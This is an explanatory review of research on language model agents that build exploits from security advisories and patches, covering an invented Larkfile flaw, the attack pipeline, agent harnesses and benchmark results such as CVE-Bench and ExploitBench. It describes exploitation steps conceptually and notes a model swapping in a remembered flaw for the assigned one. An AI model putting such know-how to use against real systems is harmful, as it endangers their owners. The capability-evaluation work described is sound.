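# Language model agents that turn security advisories into attacks

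## From a published vulnerability to an attack

When a software company releases a patch for a security flaw, it usually announces it publicly so that customers know to install it. The announcement also shows attackers where to look, and many customers take weeks or months to install the patch. Turning such an announcement into a working attack has long been specialist work. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether language model agents, AI systems that use software tools and work through many steps, can do it without human direction. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a small set of flaws when it had the public description of each, and 7% when it did not. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), from researchers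 at Anthropic, reported that one of the company's Claude models had built attacks from Firefox and Windows patches within hours.

### One vulnerability, from discovery to the last update

Suppose a company sells Larkfile, an invented program that hospitals and town councils run on their own servers to share documents. Larkfile makes a small preview of every picture a user uploads. The preview code sets aside memory based on the dimensions written in the picture file, without checking that they match the data. If the file holds more data than those dimensions allow, the excess overwrites memory that other parts of the program are using. This is a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not permit.

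For two years the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the company doesn't know about it and so has no patch. Anyone who finds it during that time can use it against every Larkfile server in the world. In March a university researcher finds it and writes privately to the company, which begins the process known as coordinated disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the usual steps. It comes from CERT/CC, an American centre that helps finders and vendors deal with each other. The company's engineers check that the report is right and rank it against the other reports they have. Then they write a patch, the change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here the patch is four lines of code that compare the two sizes.

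On 1 June the company releases the patched version together with a security advisory, a public notice describing the vulnerability, its severity and the fix. The flaw also gets an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with an identifier and a short description. The flaw is now an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that remains unpatched on some systems. Older papers, including the one by Fang and colleagues, call this a "one-day".

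The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its reaching the systems that need it. Larkfile customers whose servers update themselves have the fix within a day. One hospital tests the new version against its records system first and installs it after five weeks. A town council has forgotten that it owns a Larkfile server, which runs the old version until someone replaces it fourteen months later. Well-run products have patch gaps too. Firefox updates itself, but for the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time between a fix becoming public and its release to users was 19 days. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a Windows update to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

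Real cases are less orderly than Larkfile's. CERT/CC warns that the phases can come out of order or repeat. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, a study from about 2021, found that only 16% of the CVEs it covered followed the most common sequence of events. More than half of the vulnerabilities that attackers eventually used already had exploit code in circulation by the time the CVE entry appeared.

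### What an attacker has to do

An attacker who reads the Larkfile advisory on 1 June learns which component is at fault and how serious the fault is. To get from there to a hospital's documents takes several further pieces of work:

1. Understand the flaw. Advisories are often short on detail, so attackers compare the software before and after the patch to work out what the vendor fixed, which is called patch diffing. If the source code is public, the comparison leads straight to the four new lines. If only the compiled program is available, the attacker must first reconstruct something readable from it, without the names and structure that the programmers had in front of them.
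2. Build a test copy. The attacker needs the old version, running, and set up roughly as a victim would have it. This can be surprisingly awkward. Fang and colleagues found many published flaws hard to reproduce because descriptions were vague or the supporting software was missing.
3. Trigger the flaw. An input that does this is a proof of concept. For Larkfile it would be a picture file that makes the preview code crash.
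4. Turn the trigger into an exploit, meaning code or a series of actions that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as running commands. The attacker now has to control what the surplus data overwrites, and get round the protections that modern operating systems put in the way. If the preview code has few rights of its own, one exploit won't be enough, and the attacker needs an exploit chain: several exploits joined so that each gets past a further layer of protection.
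5. Find targets, which means organisations that run Larkfile, have it within reach of the internet and have not yet updated.
6. Act on them: deliver the exploit, avoid detection, and move from the first server to whatever is worth taking.

Some flaws take much more work to exploit than others. If the Larkfile bug had been a page that didn't ask for a password, visiting the page would have both triggered the bug and exploited it. With memory errors, turning a crash into an exploit can take a lot of work, and few people know how to do it. Xiao and colleagues write that the shortage of reverse-engineering experts has historically held up exploit development more than any other step. That makes exploit development the natural step on which to test agents, though success there doesn't show how well an agent would find targets or work inside somebody's network.

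### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it retains nothing between calls. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits.

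The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model reasons in text about what to do next and ends with a request, for instance to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. This continues until the model signals that it is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. Typical tools are a command line, a text editor, a web browser and a search engine.

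In Larkfile's case, the loop might begin with the agent reading the advisory, asking for the difference between the two versions and finding the new size check. It concludes that the old version mishandled oversized pictures and makes a file to test the idea. Nothing happens. It looks at the server's log, sees that an earlier check rejected the file, and changes the file to pass that check. Each round is fairly simple, but keeping a long series of rounds directed at the goal is hard. The agent has to remember which ideas have failed, notice when an assumption was wrong, and give up approaches that aren't working. People in the field call this planning. Some harnesses help by keeping notes for the model or by passing parts of the job to other agents.

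Because the harness matters so much, any test of an agent tests the harness and model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. A failure may come from a missing tool or a badly set task. The same guide advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task, not an incapable model. This is a reason to be careful with old findings that agents "cannot" do something.

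An agent's reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Agents behave differently from run to run, so researchers often report pass at k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If an agent has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.3 and k = 5 this is about 0.83, so a paper could truthfully report 30% or 83% for the same agent. The higher number is arguably the relevant one for an attacker with a private test copy, since failures there cost only money. A failed attempt against a live server may crash the service and alert its owner.

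A model can also do more than its maker lets customers do with it. Companies add safeguards such as refusals, filters and account checks to stop misuse. Xiao and colleagues switched the safeguards off for their tests, so their results show what the models can do but don't measure how well the safeguards work. Users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, can remove much of this protection. This is why there is interest in pre-release evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous capability before others get access to it.

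### Where to put the threshold

People who disagree about whether agents can "turn an advisory into an attack" often mean different things by the phrase. Their claims can differ on three scales.

The agent may be given different amounts of information about the flaw. With only the running software, it has to find the flaw itself. It may instead get the CVE description, the patch, or an existing trigger, each of which leaves it less to work out. In the GPT-4 experiment, removing the few sentences of description cut the success rate from 87% to 7%. These kinds of information have no strict order of usefulness. A clear description may well help more than a hard-to-read patch to a compiled program.

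What the agent achieves also varies. A crash on a test machine shows that the agent has found and understood the flaw, and an exploit there shows that it can gain something from it. Taking control of a real organisation's network is much harder, because the attacker does not know how the victim has set things up, people may be watching, and nobody will restart the server after a bad guess.

The last scale is human steering, meaning the decisions a person makes during the attack, after setting the goal. At one end is what Fang and colleagues call the "human uplift" setting, where a person carries out the attack and consults the model as a chatbot. At the other end, the person sets a goal and makes no further decisions. In between, someone might choose the targets or tell the agent to drop a failing approach. This definition excludes preparation, which can be substantial. Both Fang and colleagues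 and Xiao and colleagues had the vulnerable software running before their agents began, a job that a real attacker would have to do or delegate.

In one imaginary result, an agent receives the Larkfile patch and crashes a test copy within the hour, without help. In another, an agent receives only the advisory and takes control of a hospital's network after its operator has corrected it a dozen times. These results don't show which agent is more capable, although a newspaper could describe either as an AI that turned a published flaw into an attack. The first might never have got from the crash to an exploit, and the second might have got nowhere without its operator. For the same reason, the difference between a success rate on descriptions in 2024 and one on patches in 2026 doesn't measure progress. To measure progress on one scale (the information the agent receives, the help it gets or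 how far it takes the attack), researchers have to hold the other two fixed, and ideally the set of flaws and the budget too.

### How fast attackers were before

Xiao and colleagues offer three reference points for the time before capable agents. All of them need some correction.

The first is WannaCry, ransomware that spread to more than 300,000 computers in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. It demonstrates the patch gap, since many machines still lacked the fix two months after its release. The 59 days do not measure how long it takes to get from a patch to an exploit, because, according to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), the attackers used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency.

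Citrix Bleed was a flaw in NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to give staff remote access. Citrix published the fix on 10 October 2023, and the security firm Assetnote released a proof of concept on 24 October. Xiao and colleagues cite this two-week gap, which is how long it took for an exploit to become public. But Tenable's *CVE-2023-4966* records that attackers had been using the flaw since late August, before any patch existed, so at least one group already had its own exploit.

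The remaining figure comes from the security firm Mandiant. According to Xiao and colleagues, 16 of the 25 N-days in its 2020 analysis took a month or more to exploit, but Mandiant's own numbers suggest that most took less than a month. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) covers 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019. Attackers first exploited 42% of them, or about 25, after the patch. They exploited 12% of the 60 in the first week and another 15% in the rest of the first month. Since 27% of 60 is about 16, it seems that 16 of the 25 were exploited within a month and only about 9 later. In two cases attackers needed only hours.

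Mandiant's later data are similar over the first month. CPO Magazine reported that of the 41 N-days in Mandiant's study of flaws disclosed in 2023, attackers exploited 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. In the earlier sample, the figures were roughly 28% within a week and 64% within a month. With so few cases, the differences mean little. Long delays did become less common, and only two of the 2023 flaws went more than six months before anyone exploited them. *State of exploit development*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, found a similar pattern in a larger set of published exploits. It matched 11,079 public exploits to CVEs and found that half were published within a month of the patch.

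| Measure | Within a week of the patch | Within a month |
|---|---|---|
| N-days first exploited, 2018–19 (about 25) | about 28% | about 64% |
| N-days first exploited, disclosed in 2023 (41) | 29% | 56% |
| Public exploits with a CVE (11,079) | 23% | 50% |

The attack figures have two opposing biases. Metrick and colleagues note that they could only use the date of the first reported exploitation, so the true times are probably shorter. The samples also include only exploited flaws, while most flaws are never exploited. Of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 with a public proof of concept or exploit, 72% had no known use in attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024).

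Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025. An average can only be negative if it includes attacks that came before the patch, so much of the fall may reflect more zero-days, and the figures are a poor guide to how quickly anyone can work from an advisory. They are also not evidence about agents. Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, writes that the firm does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

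In Mandiant's 2023 data, how soon attacks began was better predicted by how hard the flaw was to exploit and how much attackers stood to gain. A missing identity check in WooCommerce Payments, an add-on for online shops, was simple enough for automated mass attacks, which began soon after an exploit became available. A memory flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software took attackers much longer, even though exploits and publicity came at once, because they had to defeat several layers of protection on each target. An agent that exploits an easy flaw on the day of the advisory is therefore doing what people already did in 2018. It would be a larger change if agents could do the same with flaws like Fortinet's, or do it cheaply for dozens of patches at a time for someone who could not have managed one.

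## GPT-4 and fifteen published vulnerabilities, 2024

In April 2024, Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, published the experiment that started this line of research. It was small and used mostly easy flaws. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so we can't infer much from the result about what agents can do today. But the arguments about what the experiment's 87% success rate measured apply to many later tests.

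### The flaws and the agent

In February 2024 the group had published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 attacked 15 websites the researchers had built with known weaknesses. For the April study, Fang and colleagues wanted flaws from real software. They took 14 from the CVE catalogue and one, ACIDRain, from a 2017 academic paper. ACIDRain concerns how an online shop's database handles simultaneous requests, and a form of it had cost a cryptocurrency exchange $50 million.

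Most of the 15 were in web applications, such as WordPress add-ons and a ticket reservation system. The others included a Python package and a program for running containers, the isolated environments in which many companies run their software. Eight were rated "high" or "critical" in severity, which measures how much damage a flaw can do, not how hard it is to exploit. None of the 15 was a memory error like the one in Larkfile. The researchers also left out closed-source software and vulnerabilities they couldn't reproduce.

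GPT-4's training data ended on 6 November 2023, and 11 of the 15 flaws became public after that. The model exploited nine of those 11, or 82%, so memorised training data can't explain most of its successes.

The agent was 91 lines of code, including debugging code. It ran GPT-4 in an ordinary loop with five kinds of tool: a web browser, a command line, web search, a file editor and a way to run code. A prompt of 1,056 tokens (words or parts of words) encouraged the model to be creative and to keep trying different approaches. The agent had no planning module and couldn't hand parts of the job to other agents.

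The researchers ran the attacks in an isolated test environment and judged by hand whether each had worked. A careless grader could count an attack that used the wrong flaw as a success. In the group's follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), an agent successfully attacked a website through a different flaw from the one under test.

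### Thirteen out of fifteen

When given the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (86.7%) at least once in five attempts, a measure known as pass at 5. Only 40% of individual attempts succeeded, or about 30 of 75.

Nine other models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models, exploited none of the vulnerabilities. Fang and colleagues thought they were much worse at using the tools. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", meaning one that appears abruptly as models improve. But they had no access to its main rivals at the time, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*. Without models of intermediate strength, the test could not distinguish an abrupt jump from a gradual improvement.

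Two open-source vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored zero. The comparison is weak because the researchers couldn't run the scanners on several flaws, including those in Python packages. They also acknowledged that the scanners can't exploit vulnerabilities on their own.

GPT-4's two failures had little to do with the difficulty of the flaws. One was in Iris, a web application that security teams use to share notes during an incident. Its menus depend on scripts running in the browser, and the agent kept trying to use buttons and forms before taking the steps that made them available. The other was in Hertzbeat, a monitoring tool. The flaw's detailed description was in Chinese and the agent's instructions were in English, which the researchers thought might have confused the model. That explanation is doubtful, because the security researcher Chris Rohlf later gave GPT-4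 the same advisory by hand and the model explained it in detail.

With a sample of only 15, chance could have affected the success rate considerably. For 13 successes out of 15, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate when the sample is small, runs from about 62% to 96%. Even that range assumes the 15 flaws were drawn at random from some larger group, and they were not.

If every attempt on every flaw had the same 40% chance of success, the pass at 5 would be 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The agent reached 87%, a shortfall of less than one flaw out of 15. Equally hard flaws would produce a result this low about a third of the time, so the shortfall is only weak evidence that some flaws were much harder than others. Such differences would lower the pass at 5 because repeated attempts on an almost hopeless flaw gain very little.

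The group's February experiment is better evidence that difficulty varies, because Fang and colleagues published a success rate for each task. GPT-4 completed two of the tasks on every attempt and four on none. Its average success rate was 42.7%. If the tasks were equally hard, it would have completed about 94% of them at least once in five attempts (pass at 5), but it completed 73.3%. So the average success rate of single runs isn't enough to predict how much an attacker would gain from more attempts.

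### What the description was worth

Without the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws, with a Wilson interval of about 1% to 30%. That is well below the interval for the agent with descriptions, so even with this small sample it is clear that the descriptions helped.

Fang and colleagues also found that the agent had identified the right flaw for five of the 15 vulnerabilities (33.3%) but exploited only one of those five. They concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

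The results only partly support this. If finding the flaw were the only difficulty, the agent should have exploited nearly all of the five it found, since it exploited 13 of 15 when it had the descriptions. A description may supply more than the identity of the flaw. One of the flaws exposed a secret key to anyone who visited a particular address in the ticket reservation system, so someone who knows the address has almost nothing left to do. In the later experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents without a description never found the address, which the public documentation didn't list.

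Another possible reason is that the agent had fewer chances to exploit each flaw. It may have identified a given flaw in only one of its five runs, leaving it one attempt instead of five. If each attempt had a 40% chance of success, the agent would exploit at most one of five such flaws about a third of the time. The researchers didn't publish the number of runs in which the agent identified each flaw, so there is no way to tell whether this happened.

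The agent's behaviour suggests that it was also bad at searching. It usually chose one type of attack and tried variations on it without going back to consider others. It took an average of 24.3 actions with the description and 21.3 without it, although the second task was much harder. Fang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the model could keep only a limited amount of text in view, and that planning and sub-agents would help.

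### The price of an exploit

An average run cost $3.52. Almost all of this paid for the 347,000 tokens the model read, mostly web pages and program output, rather than the 1,700 it wrote. Dividing $3.52 by the 40% success rate gives $8.80 per successful exploit. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, and concluded that the agent was 2.8 times cheaper.

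This comparison is very rough. The $8.80 figure counts every successful run, including repeated successes on the same flaw, but an attacker needs only one success per flaw. All 75 runs cost about $264 and produced exploits for 13 flaws, or about $20 per flaw exploited. An attacker who stopped at the first success would pay less. The human figure is a guess based on an assumed salary and the assumption that the expert always succeeds. Neither figure includes the work of setting up the vulnerable software. The estimate still shows that the cost was already low enough for an attacker to try many flaws and accept many failures.

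### Could the agent have looked up the answers?

The most damaging criticism concerned the search tool. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws. The official US vulnerability database linked to them, and most were only a few lines long. GPT-4 couldn't have memorised the newer ones because of its training cutoff, but an agent with web search could have looked them up. If it did, Rohlf argued, the experiment showed that GPT-4 was good at joining existing pieces together, not that it could work out an exploit from a description.

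The fall from 87% to 7% is consistent with either explanation. Without a description, the agent would have had less information to work from, and it also would not have known what to search for.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4 did more than copy exploits from the web. The nine models that failed ran in the same framework, so having exploits on the web was clearly not enough for a model to succeed. GPT-4 also failed in 60% of its runs, which seems high if it only had to copy a few lines from a search result. But both facts could mean that operating the tools was the hard part, which is close to Rohlf's argument.

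Rohlf also tested GPT-4 on one of the flaws, giving it only the CVE description. It failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. He tried only one flaw and doesn't mention giving the model tools or a copy of the software, which it might have used to find the missing detail. Still, withholding the search results was the right way to test the claim.

Later work has shown that the worry about search was reasonable. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) studies capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to recover hidden text. Adding web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its answers came from published solutions.

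Even if the agent copied exploits, it still had to adapt them to a particular installation and make them run. Rohlf accepted that this would save an attacker some labour. But building an exploit that nobody has published is a different ability, and it is the one that matters in the first days after an advisory.

### An easy sample and a withheld prompt

Rohlf also complained that 15 flaws are very few among the thousands published each year, and that easily reproduced flaws are likely to be simple. Later tests support his criticism. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested the three best of 20 agents on 80 web CVEs. The agents did well on simple flaws in software libraries but consistently failed on services that needed several components and a login. On *CVE-Bench* (2025), a harder set of web flaws, agents built on the newer GPT-4o exploited at most 25% when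 given a description of the flaw.

Shanchieh Yang, a cybersecurity researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, called the 87% success rate an overstatement in an interview with Gregory (2024). He said he would reject the claim as a reviewer because it generalised too far, and that the figure depended on how many times the researchers had tried. The paper does report a 40% success rate for single attempts, so readers can account for this. Yang also asked for the code and more details of the experiments.

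Nobody outside the group could check much of this. Fang and colleagues withheld the prompt from the public at OpenAI's explicit request, but offered it to researchers who asked. Rohlf objected that they had released no code or model outputs either. He thought publishing them would put nobody at risk, and that attackers should be assumed to have similar tools already. There is a reasonable case for keeping an attack prompt private, but it seems much less dangerous to publish a count of the successful runs in which the agent opened a page containing an exploit, and that count would have done much to settle the main dispute.

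### What the reruns add

The group's follow-up answers part of the criticism. Zhu and colleagues retested the original agent on 14 web flaws, all published after GPT-4's training cutoff. They mainly studied a team of agents that received no descriptions of the flaws, and they checked that the agents did not search the web for them. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts. Zhu and colleagues report the original agent's result only as a ratio, which works out to roughly 75% with descriptions and 21% without.

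| Test with GPT-4 | What the agent knew | Single runs | At least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 purpose-built websites, February 2024 | No description | 42.7% | 73.3% |
| 15 published flaws, April 2024 | CVE description | 40% | 86.7% |
| Same 15 flaws | No description | not published | 7% |
| 14 web flaws, original agent, 2026 paper | Description and location of the flaw | not stated in figures | about 75% |
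| Same 14 flaws, original agent | No description | about 4% | about 21% |
| Same 14 flaws, team of agents | No description | 18% | 42% |

So the high success rate with descriptions was not just luck, but the rerun is only a partial replication. Four of the 14 flaws had been in the original sample, and the rerun agent was told which part of each application was vulnerable in addition to being given the description. The team's account also includes the check on web searches, but it isn't clear that this check covered the original agent.

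The team's result is a better reply to Rohlf because it suggests that GPT-4 could produce at least some simple web exploits without finding them online, although the researchers supplied documents about the relevant types of attack. The success rate is not robust, though. In the paper's first version, from June 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported 53% for the team within five attempts and 33% for single runs. These rates fell to 42% and 18% after changes that included replacing some of the vulnerabilities.

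Other researchers have since tested language models on flaws that had no public exploit to copy. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) used language models to reproduce 71 of 102 CVEs, including some with no public proof of concept. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. In April 2024 Rohlf wrote that there was little evidence that agents could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. That was fair at the time, but it no longer holds. By November 2026, agents had discovered and validated vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention, according to the review *SoK* (2026).

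Kang told Dark Reading, in *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), that the agent didn't "unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do", and advised organisations to follow ordinary good security practice. In *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024), he also proposed that AI companies release a limited model to the public and a less restricted one to authorised developers. By May 2024 he had discussed the issue with policymakers and congressional staff.

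## Tests that vary how much the agent is told

Fang and colleagues tested fifteen flaws, too few to measure how much a published description helps an agent, and they compared only two conditions, with and without the description. In 2025 the same Illinois group published a larger test, *CVE-Bench*, with the same two conditions. Researchers at Cisco compared six conditions in 2026. By then, agents without a description were scoring so well on *CVE-Bench* that OpenAI stopped using it soon afterward.

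### Forty critical flaws in a sandbox

*CVE-Bench* uses 40 critical flaws in free, open-source web applications, selected from all CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. It leaves out any that worked on only one platform or that the researchers couldn't reproduce. Twelve are in content management software, mostly WordPress and its add-ons, and seven are in AI or machine learning tools. The fixed six-week window leaves less room for picking convenient cases than the 2024 sample did.

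Each application runs in its own isolated containers. The researchers wrote a working exploit for every flaw to prove that the task was possible, which typically took 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw, including the setup. The agent receives the application's address and a list of eight outcomes, any one of which counts as success:

- making the site stop responding
- reading files on the server
- creating a file on the server
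- reading a secret database table
- changing the database
- logging in as the administrator
- raising the rights of an ordinary account
- making the server contact a forbidden address

A grading program running beside the application checks for these outcomes, for instance by testing whether a database table has changed. This replaces the hand grading of 2024, but the grader doesn't check which flaw the agent used. In a payroll program, one agent logged in as administrator through a weakness in the login form, while the CVE entry described a different flaw on another page. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, but it makes the value of the description harder to measure.

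In one condition the agent gets no further information, and in the other it also gets the description of the flaw from the official US vulnerability database. The researchers call the first condition "zero-day", although all the flaws were already public. Even in that condition, the agent is told that the application has a serious flaw, which a real attacker can't be sure of.

### What GPT-4o managed

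The researchers compared three agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each agent had five attempts per task, with up to 30 rounds per attempt. Cy-Agent is a simple loop that other researchers built for capture-the-flag contests. T-Agent, the group's own design, is a team in which supervisor agents direct specialists in particular kinds of attack. For this test, its database specialists also had an automatic scanner. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent that criticises its last step before planning the next one.

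The best pass at 5 was 13% without a description and 25% with one, or about 5 and 10 of the 40 flaws. This gain is weak evidence that descriptions help. Even if they added five successes and lost none, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in 16. The paper also reports the figures inconsistently. Its introduction gives 13% as the team's score with descriptions, while its results section and conclusion give 13% without and 25% with.

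Without descriptions, 68% of the team's successful exploits were database reads, which its scanner could do largely by itself. With descriptions, the share fell to 30%. The descriptions seem to have helped the team succeed at attacks for which it had no ready-made tool.

AutoGPT did worse with descriptions than without them. According to its logs, it sometimes found a flaw that was easier to exploit than the published one when it had no description. A description can therefore also lead an agent to attempt a harder exploit.

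Most of the failures came from poor exploration. Cy-Agent, which exploited only one flaw (2.5%) when given descriptions, tended to scan every port on the target even though the instructions included the right one. In a billing system, the team's scanner confirmed a database flaw, but the supervisors then told the specialists to write the attack by hand. Twelve attempts failed before they went back to the scanner. An average run cost between $0.60 and $1.70. Descriptions did not make runs cheaper, possibly because the agents used them to investigate further.

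### Why the score was so far below 87%

GPT-4o was newer than the GPT-4 used in the 2024 experiment, so the model is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers didn't run the 2024 agent on the new flaws, so the effect of each difference between the tests is unknown.

Web search is one possible explanation, since the 2024 agent could have looked up exploits for most of the flaws it was tested on. The *CVE-Bench* descriptions may also have been less detailed. One entry, for a WordPress add-on that runs online courses, states that "multiple functions" lack a permission check, but not where those functions are. The researchers had to work that out from the patch.

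The limit of 30 rounds probably lowered scores too. GPT-4 had taken 24.3 actions on average when given descriptions, so some of its runs may well have gone past 30. The list of eight outcomes can make scores too low, because an agent gets no credit for a successful attack of another kind, or too high, because an agent gets credit for reaching a listed outcome through the wrong flaw.

OpenAI's security experts later called the flaws relatively straightforward. The 25% figure therefore seems to reflect how badly these agents explored more than a limit on what language models could do.

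### From 25% to 90%

The 2025 scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that coding model in February, reports scores on *CVE-Bench* of 90% for the model and 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Neither model had a description of the flaw or access to the application's source code.

These percentages are also harder to reach than the earlier pass-at-5 scores, because they are single-attempt rates averaged over three runs. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the benchmark to its own systems. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six missing tasks, it would have scored about 77%, three times the best 2025 score with descriptions.

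Longer runs explain part of the improvement, because the newer models can keep working after they fill their context window. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI describes the work as "almost brute-force", with the model running many commands and trying different tools. That fits the 2025 failures, which came from giving up too early or looking in too few places. OpenAI ran the benchmark again on GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had retired the benchmark as saturated by September 2026, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart.

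GPT-5.3-Codex also exploited a vulnerability without published information in one of OpenAI's simulated networks. The intended route through the network used a vulnerability from 2025. OpenAI had originally planned to let the model look it up online, but ran the test with web browsing off. The model found and exploited the flaw by probing the service directly, which GPT-5.2-Codex had failed to do. The result comes from a single scenario, in which the model needed to succeed only once in 16 trials.

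### Flaws the model may remember

A model that scores highly without being given a description of the flaw may still be relying on published information. The *CVE-Bench* flaws became public in mid-2024, and the benchmark's data and code are also public. A later model's training data may include the advisories, the exploits or discussions of the benchmark. The model could then recognise an application, recall its flaw and exploit it. The 87% and 90% scores don't distinguish this from discovering the flaw.

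OpenAI has seen a model fall back on its memory in a similar test, ExploitBench. The test consists of 41 published flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent receives a short description, the source code and the patch, and earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to running its own code. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI believes exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to build a working exploit for the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one.

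OpenAI therefore made a second version out of vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on these and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model's results. Memory may not account for the whole fall from 100%. The older score takes the best of five attempts and gives partial credit, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution. The recent flaws may also be harder. Still, the drop is clearly a reason to be suspicious of scores on old flaws. Astra also found two unknown vulnerabilities during the newer test and used them in its exploit chains, so not all of its successes there came from following the patch.

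### Which documents help

A vulnerability usually has several public documents, and an attacker may have only some of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, gave 17 models six different combinations:

| Level | What the model received |
|---|---|
| 1 | CVE description |
| 2 | Description and CVE identifier |
| 3 | The same, plus the US database record |
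| 4 | Description, identifier and the security advisory on GitHub, but no database record |
| 5 | Description, identifier, database record and advisory |
| 6 | Everything in level 5, plus related material from GitHub |

A database record typically contains the type of flaw, its severity, the affected versions and links to further reading. Related material on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can include code changes and discussions of the bug.

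The test set had 68 CVEs. Forty-six let an attacker run commands on another machine, and 22 let an attacker access files outside the permitted folder. Each model wrote a draft exploit from the documents. GPT-5.2 then compared the draft with a public exploit by a human expert and scored it out of 26.

Every model did better with more information. The clearest gain came between levels 2 and 3, when the models received the database record, and the higher levels added little. The strongest models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, did well at all six levels, while the smaller ones varied more. This is some evidence that better models depend less on having every document. They could also have remembered the reference exploits, which had been public, in some cases for years.

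The bigger weakness is that the researchers didn't run the exploits. A language model can rate a draft as correct even if it fails on a real system, and Chen and colleagues themselves recommend that running the code remain the main test of correctness. Seven of the 26 points are for safety precautions and documentation, which are weak evidence of whether an attack works.

Refusals probably distorted the scores as well. On flaws that let an attacker run commands, GPT-5 scored 4.10 at level 5, below the older GPT-4o at 7.09 and far below o3 at 16.96. GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits in early tests, so its low score is more likely due to refusals than to a lack of ability.

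Advisories and code changes may still help an agent, even though the gain after level 3 was small. These models wrote their drafts without trying them out. An agent with a running test copy of the software can immediately check whether it has understood a detail from a patch.

A model can also learn information through training. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on public exploits for about 4,500 other CVEs. Its score on the command-running flaws rose from 6.58 to 9.38, but its score on the file-access flaws fell from 13.53 to 10.18. They suspect the training helped with attacks that take several steps of reasoning, but not with simple ones that depend more on memorised patterns.

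ZeroDayBench, also from 2026, tests agents at five levels of information. It measures whether they can find and patch vulnerabilities, not whether they can attack them, so its scores can't replace the missing results from the unrun exploits.

### How much of the work the advisory does

| Model and flaws | Measure | No description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 15 flaws, 2024 | Once in five attempts | 7% | 87% |
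| GPT-4, 14 web flaws, 2026 paper | Once in five attempts | about 21% | about 75%, with the location also given |
| GPT-4o, 40 web flaws, 2025 | Once in five attempts | 13% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 34 of the 40 | Single attempts | 87% | not reported |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 34 of the 40 | Single attempts | 90% | not reported |

GPT-5.3-Codex already solves 90% of the flaws without a description, so a description can add at most 10 percentage points. Descriptions added 80 points for GPT-4 in 2024 and 12 for GPT-4o in 2025, but these numbers don't form a trend because the flaws and the agents changed each time.

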